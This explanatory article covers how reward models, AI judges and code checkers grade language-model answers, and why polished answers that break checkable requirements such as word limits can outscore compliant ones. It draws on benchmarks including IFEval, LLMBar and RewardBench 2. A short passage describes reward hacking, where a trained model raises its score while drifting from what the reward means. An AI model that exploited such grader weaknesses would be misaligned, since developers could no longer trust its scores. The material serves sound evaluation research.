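# Reward models and AI graders that favour polish over compliance with checkable requirements

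## How reward models, AI judges and code checkers score an answer

Developers of language models need to grade far more answers than people could read, so they leave much of the grading to software. A reward model is a neural network that learns from human comparisons of answers and gives each answer a single quality score. An AI judge is a general language model prompted to grade answers. A code checker is a short program that tests one condition and returns pass or fail. Developers use the results both to rank models and to train them, so a model can learn to make errors that the grader misses.

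Suppose a user asks for a text message of at most 15 words telling customers that Friday's delivery will come on Saturday instead. One answer reads, "Hello! We're so sorry, but your Friday delivery will now arrive on Saturday instead. Thank you so much for your patience and understanding, and have a lovely day!" It is warm and courteous, but it is 28 words long. Another answer, with no apology or thanks, takes eight words: "Your Friday delivery will come on Saturday instead." The word limit is a hard requirement because an answer either meets it or doesn't, and anyone can check by counting. The warmth and smooth phrasing are polish. Whether the first answer loses enough for its 13 extra words to outweigh its polish depends on how the grader scores answers.

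### Reward models

The training data for a reward model consists of pairs of answers to the same request. In each pair, an annotator marks the better answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Developers then add a small layer to an existing language model. This layer usually turns the model's internal state at the last token of the answer (a word or a piece of one) into a single number (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

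The Bradley-Terry formula, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues also use in *RewardBench 2* (2025), links those numbers to the annotators' choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Suppose the long message scores 8 and the short one 6. The exponent is −2, e^(−2) is about 0.135, and the probability is 1/1.135, or about 0.88, so the reward model predicts that annotators would pick the long message 88 times in 100. Scores of 108 and 106 would give the same prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores.

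Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. If the annotator picked the long message, this loss is 0.13 and the update is small. If the annotator picked the short one because it met the word limit, the loss is 2.13 and the update raises the short message's score relative to the long one's.

Such a pair doesn't include the annotator's reason for choosing one answer over the other. An answer that lost for breaking a word limit gets the same label as one that lost for a single clumsy sentence. Annotators sometimes mark how strongly they prefer the winner, but according to Lambert the most common practice is to keep only which answer won. Meta used a margin term for Llama 2 that preserved some of the preference strength, then removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements.

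Training also does less to widen the gap between two scores as the gap grows, and this effect weakens quickly. The slope of the loss equals one minus the predicted probability of the annotator's choice, so it is 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and below 0.01 when it leads by 5. Once compliant answers lead by a few points in the training pairs, those pairs do almost nothing to widen the lead. On a different request, polish may be enough to overcome a lead of that size.

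### AI judges

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes the basic formats for an AI judge. In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a request with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it receives one answer and assigns an overall score. Zheng and colleagues also propose giving the judge a reference solution where one exists, for instance in mathematics. Ranking many models by pairwise comparison takes many comparisons, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single-answer grading avoids this problem, but it may miss small differences between two answers, and its scores can shift when the judge model changes. The order of the answers can also affect a pairwise verdict, so Zheng and colleagues run each comparison twice with the positions swapped and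 count a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Their pairwise prompt tells the judge to choose the assistant that better follows the user's instructions. It lists factors to consider, including helpfulness, depth, creativity and level of detail, and tells the judge not to let length influence the evaluation. The prompt has no separate item for whether an answer keeps to a word limit, so the judge has to weigh that against depth or detail within one overall verdict, and its short explanation may not mention the limit.

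A checklist splits the overall verdict into separate judgements. InFoBench, an earlier benchmark cited in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), breaks each request into atomic requirements and has an AI judge rate them one at a time. For the delivery message, the judge would rate separately whether the text gives the new day and whether it stays within 15 words. A rubric adds weights or priorities to such a list. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. It labels the requirement of exactly five distinct artifacts a "Hard Rule" and clear, well-organised writing a "Principle". For training, someone still has to decide how to combine the separate marks into one number, often a weighted sum.

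### Code checkers

Code can check a word limit without judgement. A checker for the delivery message can split the text at the spaces, count the pieces and compare the total with 15. It fails the long message and passes the short one. It would also pass an irrelevant message, such as the single word "banana", because it tests only the word limit.

The best-known collection of such checkers is IFEval, introduced in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023). It covers 25 types of requirement, such as a minimum number of sentences, a forbidden word, a reply entirely in lowercase or output in JSON (a standard data format). A simple deterministic program tests each one. IFEval leaves out requests like "write with a funny tone" because readers could reasonably disagree about whether an answer complied.

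To write IFEval's test prompts, the team first added one to three randomly chosen requirements to a base request. They then used a language model to find and remove illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and to rephrase the remaining prompts. They checked and edited every prompt by hand, and the final set has 541 prompts. IFEval reports the share of individual requirements that a model meets and, as a stricter measure, the share of prompts in which it meets all of them.

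Even these checkers make mistakes. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks break an exact text match and the program reports a violation, though most readers would not see one. IFEval therefore has a loose score as well as a strict one. The loose version checks eight variants of each answer, removing the formatting marks, the first line, the last line or some combination of these, and passes the answer if any variant passes. The cake email then passes, but so can answers that break the instruction. If the long delivery message had its thanks on a separate last line, dropping that line would leave 14 words, and the loose score would count the answer as compliant.

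### Selection and training

The simplest way to use a score is best-of-N selection, which samples N answers to a request, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The customers therefore get the 28-word text, which scores 8, rather than the one that scores 6. The harm is limited to that answer because best-of-N selection doesn't change the model.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Most set-ups also penalise the language model for drifting too far from its starting version. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works in much the same way, but uses a checking function instead of a reward model. For computer code, the function might return 1 if the program passes every test and 0 if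 it fails any, which Lambert calls "simple gating". Other versions give a score in proportion to the tests passed, or add a reward model's score to the checker's.

A popular algorithm for both is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of answers to one request and gives each an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

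A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose the model writes four delivery messages and the reward model scores them 8, 6, 5 and 5. The message that scored 8 exceeds the length limit and the other three respect it. The mean is 6, so the differences are 2, 0, −1 and −1. The standard deviation is 1.22 if we divide the sum of squared differences by four, or 1.41 if we divide it by three. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on training algorithms of this family, notes that the estimate depends on this convention, but the signs are the same either way. The table uses 1.22 for the reward model, and the same convention for a code checker that gives 1 for compliance and 0 otherwise.

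| Answer | Within 15 words? | Reward model score | Advantage from that score | Advantage from a code checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long message | No | 8 | +1.63 | −1.73 |
| Short message 1 | Yes | 6 | 0 | +0.58 |
| Short message 2 | Yes | 5 | −0.82 | +0.58 |
| Short message 3 | Yes | 5 | −0.82 | +0.58 |

With the reward model's scores, training reinforces only the answer that violates the requirement. The best compliant message is neither reinforced nor penalized, and the other two become less likely. When the reward arrives only at the end of an answer, *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token in it, so training reinforces the surplus thanks and good wishes as much as the words about Saturday.

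Deducting points for the violation helps only if the deduction is large enough, and the threshold differs between best-of-4 selection and training. In best-of-4, a deduction of just over 2 is enough, because the long message then scores below the message that got a 6. Training keeps reinforcing the long message until its score drops below the group mean, which takes a deduction of more than 2.67. With a deduction of 2.5, the long message scores 5.5 against a group mean of 5.375, so it would not be selected, but training would still make it slightly more likely.

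If all four messages break the limit, the checker gives each one 0, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the limit from that group. A reward model would still score the four differently, but might do so entirely on polish.

Each update of this kind is small, but a training run has many of them. According to Lambert, the reward typically keeps rising during over-optimisation while quality by other measures peaks and then declines. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises its measured reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to represent. A model that learned to write charming 28-word texts when the limit was 15 words would be a mild case.

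### The exchange rate inside a single score

A grader that boils an answer down to one number has to set polish against compliance somewhere. In the simplest version,

score = a × polish + b × compliance

where compliance is 1 if the answer meets the requirement and 0 if it doesn't. The violating answer earns only a times its polish. The compliant one earns a times its own polish, plus b. The violating answer therefore wins whenever a times its lead in polish is greater than b, or in other words whenever the lead exceeds b/a. That ratio is the exchange rate, the amount of polish that buys off one violation.

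Let a be 1 and b be 2, and give the long message 8 for polish and the short one 4. The scores are 8 and 6, as before. The long message wins despite breaking the requirement, because its polish lead of 4 is larger than the exchange rate of 2. Raising b to 3 lifts the short message to 7, which still loses. With b at 5 the short message wins, but a message that broke the requirement and led by 6 on polish would beat it.

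The formula is a simplification. Real reward models have no separate terms for polish and compliance. A network computes the score from the whole text at once, and the penalty for a violation may well vary with the request, the type of requirement and how badly the answer misses it. Polish is not a single quantity either. Even under the formula, polish can't always make up for a violation. If polish runs only from 0 to 10 and b is more than ten times a, it never can, and the sum behaves like a gate, a rule that withholds the reward when a required condition fails. So besides knowing that a grader penalises violations, one needs to know how large the penalty is compared with the differences in polish among the answers it will score.

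### Three ways for the wrong answer to win

When the long message beats the short one, the grader may have missed the violation, or detected it and deducted too little. Or the grader may have marked every item correctly, but the formula that combines the marks let other merits make up for the failure (compensation). A missed violation calls for a code checker or a better judge, while too small a deduction calls for different training comparisons or a heavier weight. Compensation calls for a different formula, and a better judge would not fix it.

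It is fairly easy to establish that an AI judge has missed a violation by asking it only whether the text has at most 15 words and comparing its reply with the count. If it answers "yes" for the 28-word message, it is wrong. A correct reply doesn't prove that the judge considered the limit when scoring, because a judge that can count words when asked may still overlook the limit when its prompt asks for an overall impression. An explanation written alongside the overall score is better evidence if it mentions the limit.

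A reward model outputs only a score, so testing whether it penalises a violation means comparing scores. A clean test keeps both messages the same and raises the limit in the request from 15 words to 30, so that both comply. Shortening the long message instead would also change its polish. Bradley-Terry scores are only comparable between answers to the same request, so the test compares the gap between the two messages under each limit. If the long message leads by 4 points under the 30-word limit and by 2 under the 15-word limit, the violation reduces its lead by 2 points. If it leads by 4 under both, the violation has no effect, and the scores can't show whether the network failed to detect it or detected it and gave it no weight.

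Whether a 2-point deduction is too small depends on a standard outside the grader. The request sets that standard here, because the sender wrote "at most" and a text over the limit is therefore of no use, however kind it sounds. Other cases are less obvious. A reader who asked for about 200 words may prefer an excellent 230-word answer to a dull 200-word one, and in that case a grader that scores the longer answer higher has made no mistake.

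Compensation is easiest to demonstrate where the scoring formula is written down, as in a rubric or any other weighted sum. Suppose a rubric gives 3 points for keeping to the limit and 2 each for a greeting, an apology and thanks. A judge that marks every item correctly gives 6 points to a long message that has all three courtesies but exceeds the limit, and 3 to a short one that only keeps to the limit. One can then recompute the totals from the same marks, giving zero to any answer over the limit. If this reverses the order, as it does here, the wrong ranking came from the formula rather than the judge's marks.

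When a reward comes only from code checkers, meeting some requirements can also compensate for failing another. Pyatkin and colleagues compute the reward for a request with several requirements as a weighted sum, so with equal weights an answer that meets four out of five still gets most of the reward. A reward model gives only an overall score, with no separate marks to recompute, so it is usually hard to tell whether a failed requirement carried a low penalty or was offset by the answer's strengths.

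## Human comparisons as a source of the preference for polish

Reward models learn from raters' choices without seeing their reasons, so they can learn raters' mistakes too. For example, raters might overlook an error because an answer sounds confident, or choose the longer of two answers slightly more often than not. Experiments since 2023 have studied both what influences raters and what models learn from their choices.

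### Which errors lower a rater's score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what an overall score captures by giving the same 900 texts to two groups of crowdworkers. The texts were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they thought important. The other checked each text for ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, going off topic or getting a fact wrong. A regression then estimated how many points each type of error lowered the overall score.

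Refusals lowered the score the most. Factual errors and misstatements of information in the request lowered it much less. Four of the ten errors had no measurable effect, but these were the rarest. The error closest to breaking a hard requirement is "formatting", which covers any failure to meet a length or format requirement in the prompt. It appeared in 1.1% to 5.0% of each system's texts, often enough that it should be among the six errors that lowered the score. However, the prompts contained few requirements for raters to check. The summary prompts were an article followed by "Generate a summary", and the how-to prompts only asked how to do something.

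The team also tested whether tone affects which errors people notice. Hidden instructions made the models write assertively or cautiously, crowdworkers marked the errors, and the three researchers checked 300 examples to estimate the true rates. Without any instruction on tone, crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of answers and the researchers in 20.3%. When the answers were assertive, crowdworkers reported fewer errors (2.2%), although the researchers found more (24.6%). When the answers were cautious, crowdworkers reported more (7.1%) and the researchers found fewer (12.5%).

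Tone had no significant effect on how often crowdworkers reported formatting errors, possibly because a wrong length or format is visible on the page, while finding a wrong fact takes a search. But the researchers found no formatting errors in the ordinary or assertive answers they checked, so the experiment could hardly have shown raters missing one.

Overall quality scores rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although Hosking and colleagues could not tell which caused the other. In their study, the crowdworkers who had checked for errors also gave overall scores, which in almost every case tracked the errors more closely than did the scores from the group with no checklist. Human comparisons therefore depend partly on what raters have just been told to look for. The raters for a creative-writing reward model at Tencent, for example, were told to consider adherence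 to the request.

### How a slight tilt in the data grows

Length is the best-studied case of a reward model exaggerating a pattern in its data. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three sets of comparisons, WebGPT, Stack and RLCD. They then used each reward model to train a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual algorithm for RLHF at the time. Only the WebGPT labels came from people hired to compare answers. The Stack labels came from upvotes on technical questions, and a language model generated the RLCD pairs from prompts for better and worse answers.

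| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward score with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
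| Win rate over the starting model, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, always picking the longer answer would match the human label only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. The team sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On WebGPT, rewards barely rose within bins, so nearly all of the overall gain came from the model writing longer answers.

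The runs in the last row of the table used no reward model. Their reward was 1 − |length/target − 1|, which peaks when an answer hits a target length, and they did about as well as runs with the learned reward. AI judges decided these win rates and may favour length themselves. Such a preference can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer texts on WebGPT (141 tokens against 118) but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model prevented repetitive padding and pushed the model towards more descriptive answers.

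They also tracked the score gap for each training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the reward model had barely learned to tell those answers apart. In most of the pairs it separated confidently, the longer answer was the preferred one. When it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. Length seems to have been the easiest pattern to find in data that was otherwise hard to learn from.

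Balancing the WebGPT data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often removed the correlation between reward and length, but it cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to chance. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured how little biased data it takes to make a reward model favour formatting. They first trained a reward model on comparisons from which they had deleted every answer containing bold text or lists. They then tested it on 200 pairs per feature, each consisting of a formatted answer and the same answer with the formatting removed. The reward model scored the version with a list higher in 51% of pairs and the version with bold text higher in 57.5%. The team then added pairs to the training data in which the formatted version won. When these made up 0.7% of the data,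 at most about 500 pairs, the figures rose to 77.5% for lists and 88% for bold. For lists, 0.14% was enough to reach 71.5%.

These planted pairs differed only in formatting, so they gave a much cleaner signal than ordinary comparisons do, but human choices in ordinary comparisons lean the same way. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare anonymous models, Zhang and colleagues found that winning answers were longer and had more bold text and lists than losing ones. GPT-4's choices usually showed a stronger lean. When people chose, winning answers averaged 192 words and losing answers 160. When GPT-4 chose, on different prompts, the averages were 325 and 239.

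All the reward models in the experiment pushed a Llama model towards using more bold text and lists, including the reward model that had never seen either in its own training. Methods that keep sampling and scoring new answers amplified the bias more than a single round of training on a fixed set did.

### People and graders on matched answers

These findings don't show whether the graders favour polish more than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* by giving the same pairs of answers to graders and people. To make each pair, GPT-4o rewrote an answer to add one feature, such as extra length, list structure or jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it, so both versions were GPT-4o rewrites. For each of five features, three people judged 100 pairs.

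Averaged over the features, four reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. The reward models favoured the version with more jargon in 47.5% of pairs, and people did so in 20.9%. People therefore usually rejected padding when it was the only difference. Longer answers still tend to win in ordinary comparison data, because they often contain more information. A reward model trained on such data can learn to reward the length without checking for the information.

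Part of the 39.4% reflects disagreement among the human raters. The study's agreement measure, which counts a 3–0 vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two thirds, was 71.9% for length. The raters were therefore unanimous on only about one length pair in six, and no grader could match such narrow majorities very reliably.

In the data used to train these reward models, some of the same features were more common in the winning answers. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer was structured as a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time. When Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further on pairs in which the answer with the added feature lost, the models' average rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. This suggests that the choice of comparisons is part of the cause, and that a modest number of corrective examples only partly fixes the problem.

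In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) ran a similar test on five AI judges. For each of 50 questions, a language model produced the same content in markdown (markup for headings, bullet points and bold text) and in plain prose. The judges compared each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, which was the expected verdict. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so 0 means no overall preference and +1 means markdown won every time.

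| | Bias score, all topics | Bias score, maths and reasoning | Bias score, creative writing | Chose markdown on the 30 pairs also shown to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |
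| Two people | – | – | – | 57% |

The human figure comes from only two annotators, Soumik and one volunteer, who chose markdown in 63% and 50% of the 30 pairs respectively and agreed on just 53%. Soumik puts the margin of error at about 13 percentage points either way. That calculation appears to treat the 60 verdicts as independent, although they cover the same 30 pairs twice, so the real uncertainty could be larger. The gap between the human and model figures is still convincing for the two Gemini models, but not for Llama, whose 73% is barely above the top of the human range. The experiments ran between April and June 2025, so the judges are also no longer current.

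### The case for rewarding clear presentation

Some of this preference may be justified. Readers find a well-organised answer easier to use, so a grader that ignored presentation would ignore something they care about. The best evidence comes from the list comparisons in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, where the reward models scored the structured version higher in 89.5% of pairs and people chose it about as often. When the reward models were trained to mark lists down, their conflict with the human majority rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, although with 100 pairs a change of that size could be chance.

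The topic scores in Soumik's test support the same conclusion. Most of the judges favoured markdown far more for maths than for creative writing, and Claude Sonnet 4's score fell from +1.00 for maths to 0.00 for creative writing. A fixed preference for bullet points would not vary this much by topic. Soumik suggests that the judges may favour markdown on technical questions because it makes the answers easier to read.

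Length can also be useful. The raters in Hosking and colleagues' study gave longer answers higher scores until repetition became a problem, and Singhal and colleagues accept that a longer answer may be more informative. Soumik separated useful length from padding by testing both truncated and padded answers. All five judges chose a complete answer over a truncated one at least 88% of the time. Their preference for padded answers ranged from +0.44 for Llama to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, where positive values favour the longer version.

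The argument is therefore fairly strong for lists in factual and technical answers. It is weak for padding and jargon, which people mostly rejected and reward models chose about twice as often as people did. It also doesn't apply when the request rules out the polish, for instance by setting a word limit or asking for plain text.

### When one answer is worse

A grader's preference for formatting between answers with equal content doesn't show that it would favour formatting over compliance. When two answers comply equally and differ only in polish, even a grader that gives polish very little weight will pick the more polished one every time. A judge that picks markdown in 97% of such pairs may be using it only as a tie-breaker, and might choose the plain version if only that version met the word limit. The percentage measures how consistent the preference is, but whether polish outweighs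 compliance depends on how strong the preference is.

In *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 600 research ideas from machine-learning conference papers in 15 ways each. Some versions changed only the style, making the idea wordier, grander or more confident. Others removed its support or introduced a logical flaw. Restyling alone changed 4.6% of the places in the judges' top 5 and 15.9% of those in the top 30. Some of these changes may have been deserved, since human checkers thought about 9% of the restyled ideas they sampled were no longer equal in quality to the originals.

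Four general-purpose judges scored a sound idea in plain language above a weak one in persuasive language in 55.4% of cases on average, with results ranging from 1% for Llama-3.1-8B to 94% for Qwen3.5-4B. The same judges did no better on pairs that differed in substance without the added hype, scoring the stronger idea higher 50.4% of the time. Equal scores counted as failures in both tests. Much of the problem seems to be that the judges didn't notice the weakness.

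Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, tried to rule that out. They began with pairs in which people had already picked the better answer, and had a language model add a feature such as attractive formatting to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. They used a second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to filter out pairs where the rewriting seemed to have changed which answer was better. They then took the verdicts that a grader had got right before the rewriting and measured how many flipped.

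Changes in formatting flipped between 12.2% and 61.9% of correct verdicts among 11 AI judges, and between 20.4% and 50.2% among seven reward models, depending on the grader. Each grader had ranked these answers correctly before the formatting changed, so the flips are less likely to reflect a simple failure to tell good answers from bad. Overall accuracy was a poor guide to robustness. Two reward models were right about 83% of the time on the original pairs, but across all the features tested, one had 11.4% of its correct verdicts flipped and the other 23.3%.

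Zhou, Huang and colleagues report that the better answer's average lead fell only slightly for two of the most robust reward models, from 9.15 to 8.54 points and from 4.36 to 4.01. These figures are averaged over nine kinds of change, including length, tone and formatting. Since the losses were small relative to the leads, the flips probably came mostly from pairs that were already close.

In this test, an answer could count as worse because raters liked it less overall, even if it broke no stated requirement. LLMBar and RewardBench 2 include pairs in which one answer is more polished and the other complies better with the requirements.

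## LLMBar and RewardBench 2: choosing the answer that complies

The most direct test of whether a grader puts compliance ahead of polish is to make it choose between them. Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) built LLMBar to do this in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, using 419 requests, each with one answer that follows the request and one that doesn't. Three later tests come closer to hard requirements, with rules about length, keywords or emoji, but their designers did not set out to make the wrong answer more polished.

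### How LLMBar makes the wrong answer attractive

One hundred of the pairs come from existing collections of human comparisons, where the labels often reflect only taste. In one case, the request was for any yes-or-no question, and "Did you have lunch today?" was labelled better than "Did you attend the meeting?" Zeng and colleagues discarded pairs like this, or edited them until one answer was objectively better.

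The other 319 pairs are adversarial, meaning that the wrong answer is there to mislead the grader. The team made candidates in four ways:

- For 134 pairs, they took a request and searched the same dataset for one that was similar but not equivalent. A fairly weak model, a LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, answered the original request. The wrong answer was the dataset's own reply to the similar request, which a person or a stronger model had written.
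- For 92 pairs, GPT-4 altered the request and ChatGPT answered the altered version. A question about the phrase "smaller fish to fry", for example, became one about "bigger fish to fry".
- For 47 pairs, GPT-4 wrote an answer that was supposed to look right without being any help. Most of its attempts were either correct or obviously bad, so few were usable.
- The team wrote the remaining 46 pairs by hand.

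One of the handwritten pairs answers the question "What happened on October 1, 2017 in Catalonia?" The right answer is a single sentence, "There was an independence referendum." The wrong one is a fluent paragraph about Catalonia's location, language, economy and independence movement, and it never mentions the referendum.

The team filtered the candidate pairs from the first three methods. Four ChatGPT-based judges compared each pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts. If most of the eight were right, the team dropped the pair as too easy. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected any errors. In one of these pairs, the request was for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. LLaMA had answered 144, which the team corrected to 96. The other answer, labelled as the wrong one, explains a general formula but never gives a number.

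Because of this filter, the adversarial set over-represents pairs that ChatGPT misjudged. It can show that a grader is vulnerable to such pairs, but not how often they occur in ordinary use.

### What the judges of 2023 got wrong

Co-authors who had not worked on the pairs judged a sample of 60 adversarial pairs. Two people judged each pair, and they agreed on 57 (95%). That figure measures their agreement with each other, not their accuracy against the official label. If their mistakes were independent, each person was right about 97% of the time.

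The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each grader chose the answer that followed the request. Guessing would score 50. The adversarial average weights the four methods equally.

| Grader | Ordinary pairs | Similar request | Altered request | Disguised unhelpful answer | Handwritten | Adversarial average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
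| GPT-4, with rules | 95.5 | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4, with rules, its own criteria and a reference answer | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward model trained on human labels | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| Reward model trained on AI labels | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 31.1 |

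These graders are now several generations old, so their scores are useful mainly for showing the kinds of mistake graders make. ChatGPT's 32.0 is low partly because the filter kept the pairs that ChatGPT got wrong. The reward models weren't used in the filtering, so their scores are better evidence. A grader that missed every violation and had no preference for polish would still be right about half the time. The reward model trained on human labels was right only 38% of the time, so something about the wrong answers must have led it to prefer them. The filter may have lowered this score too, since answers that mislead one language model may well mislead others.

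The rules in the second row are a short addition to the prompt that tells the judge to put precise compliance with the instruction ahead of helpfulness, accuracy or level of detail. They raised GPT-4's adversarial average from 73.1 to 80.8 without adding information about any particular request, so GPT-4 had probably detected some of the violations under the plain prompt but given them too little weight. The gains by column fit this explanation. Accuracy rose by 14.5 points where the wrong answer replied to a similar request, which is fairly easy to detect, but by only 1.1 points where GPT-4 had disguised an unhelpful answer. But the rules also specify that an answer should contain no more and no less than was requested, so they may also have made GPT-4 read more carefully.

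GPT-4 did best when it first wrote up to three questions about what a good answer needed, along with its own reference answer. When the request was for three health tips, its first question was whether the answer gave exactly three. With the rules in place, asking GPT-4 to explain its reasoning before the verdict lowered the adversarial average from 80.8 to 76.6. Zeng and colleagues observed that the reasoning often leaned further towards the more polished answer.

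A short program could not check for most of the violations in LLMBar. In 226 of the 319 adversarial pairs, the wrong answer responds to a different request, which is a much more serious fault than running 13 words over a limit. Zeng and colleagues also tested some extra requests with strict rules about wording, and these were difficult for the judges too.

### The Tsinghua pairs: one broken requirement or several

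In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested graders on finer violations. They built 444 pairs at Tsinghua University to evaluate RewardAgent, which adds code checks to a reward model's score. They called the set IFBench, a name Ai2 also uses for a different test.

Each request contains several requirements, worked into the wording instead of listed at the end. Some concern length, format or keywords, and others content and style, which are harder to check objectively. GPT-4o wrote eight answers to every request. The team paired an answer that met all the requirements with one that didn't, and sorted the pairs by how many requirements the rejected answer broke. Guessing would again score 50.

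| Grader | Three or more broken (47 pairs) | Two broken (133 pairs) | One broken (264 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 87.2 | 68.4 | 56.1 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B (reward model) | 72.3 | 66.2 | 59.5 |
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 66.2 | 54.4 |
| o3-mini | 81.9 | 76.3 | 64.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 74.4 | 64.0 |

With 264 pairs, a grader that guessed at random would score between 44% and 56% in about 95 tests out of 100. GPT-4o's 54.4% is within that range and Skywork's 56.1% is barely outside it. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better but still chose the wrong answer more than a third of the time.

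The decline from left to right doesn't show why the graders failed. An answer with three violations gives a grader three chances to detect one, and if it detects them all, the small deductions add up. A rough calculation suggests that something else also contributed. Suppose each violation lowers the score by a fixed number of points and the rest of the gap between two answers is random and normally distributed. Skywork's 56.1% for one violation would then imply about 62% for two and 68% for three, but it scored 68.4% and 87.2%. Some answers in the first group broke more than three requirements, and such answers may also be carelessly written in ways that a grader can detect without checking any requirement.

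A further limitation is that GPT-4o wrote all the answers in the pairs, and *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) also lists it as the annotator. If it overlooked a violation while labelling, the label may be wrong, and wrong labels pull every grader's score towards 50. This matters most when the rejected answer supposedly breaks only one requirement, because one misjudgement then makes the label meaningless. Some of the decline may therefore come from the labels rather than the graders.

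### RewardBench 2: four answers and a code checker

Labels assigned by code avoid most of this problem. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is a general test of graders with 1,865 prompts in six areas. One area, Precise Instruction Following, has 160 prompts and uses code to check the answers. Each prompt combines a real user's question with a requirement from Ai2's IFBench, such as "Please use an emoji at the end of every sentence" after a question about the root meaning of the word "politics". The grader gets one answer that meets the requirement and three that don't, so guessing would score 25%. Two of the failing answers about politics contain emoji, but only at the end of a passage of several sentences.

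All four answers to a prompt come from the same model. Malik and colleagues chose this design because they thought it unclear whether a poor answer that meets the requirement is better than an excellent one that misses it. Using one model keeps the quality roughly equal, so the question seldom arises. For the same reason, they left out requirements that tend to spoil the answer, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet. They also checked by hand that complying had not made the right answers worse.

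Another area, Focus, is a useful comparison because it uses LLMBar's method. A language model alters the user's request, and the three wrong answers are responses to the altered versions. Guessing scores 25 there too.

| Grader | Focus | Precise Instruction Following |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 98.4 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.5 | 61.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 92.1 | 54.4 |
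| Claude Opus 4 | 86.2 | 41.9 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 93.2 | 40.3 |

By 2025, good graders could usually reject an answer to the wrong question, but many still failed to pick the one answer that put its emoji in the right places. Focus is probably easier than LLMBar, since it wasn't filtered for pairs that fool a judge and didn't use a stronger model to write the wrong answers. Even so, the gap was large for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which was right on 93.2% of the Focus prompts and 40.3% of the prompts with precise requirements such as emoji placement.

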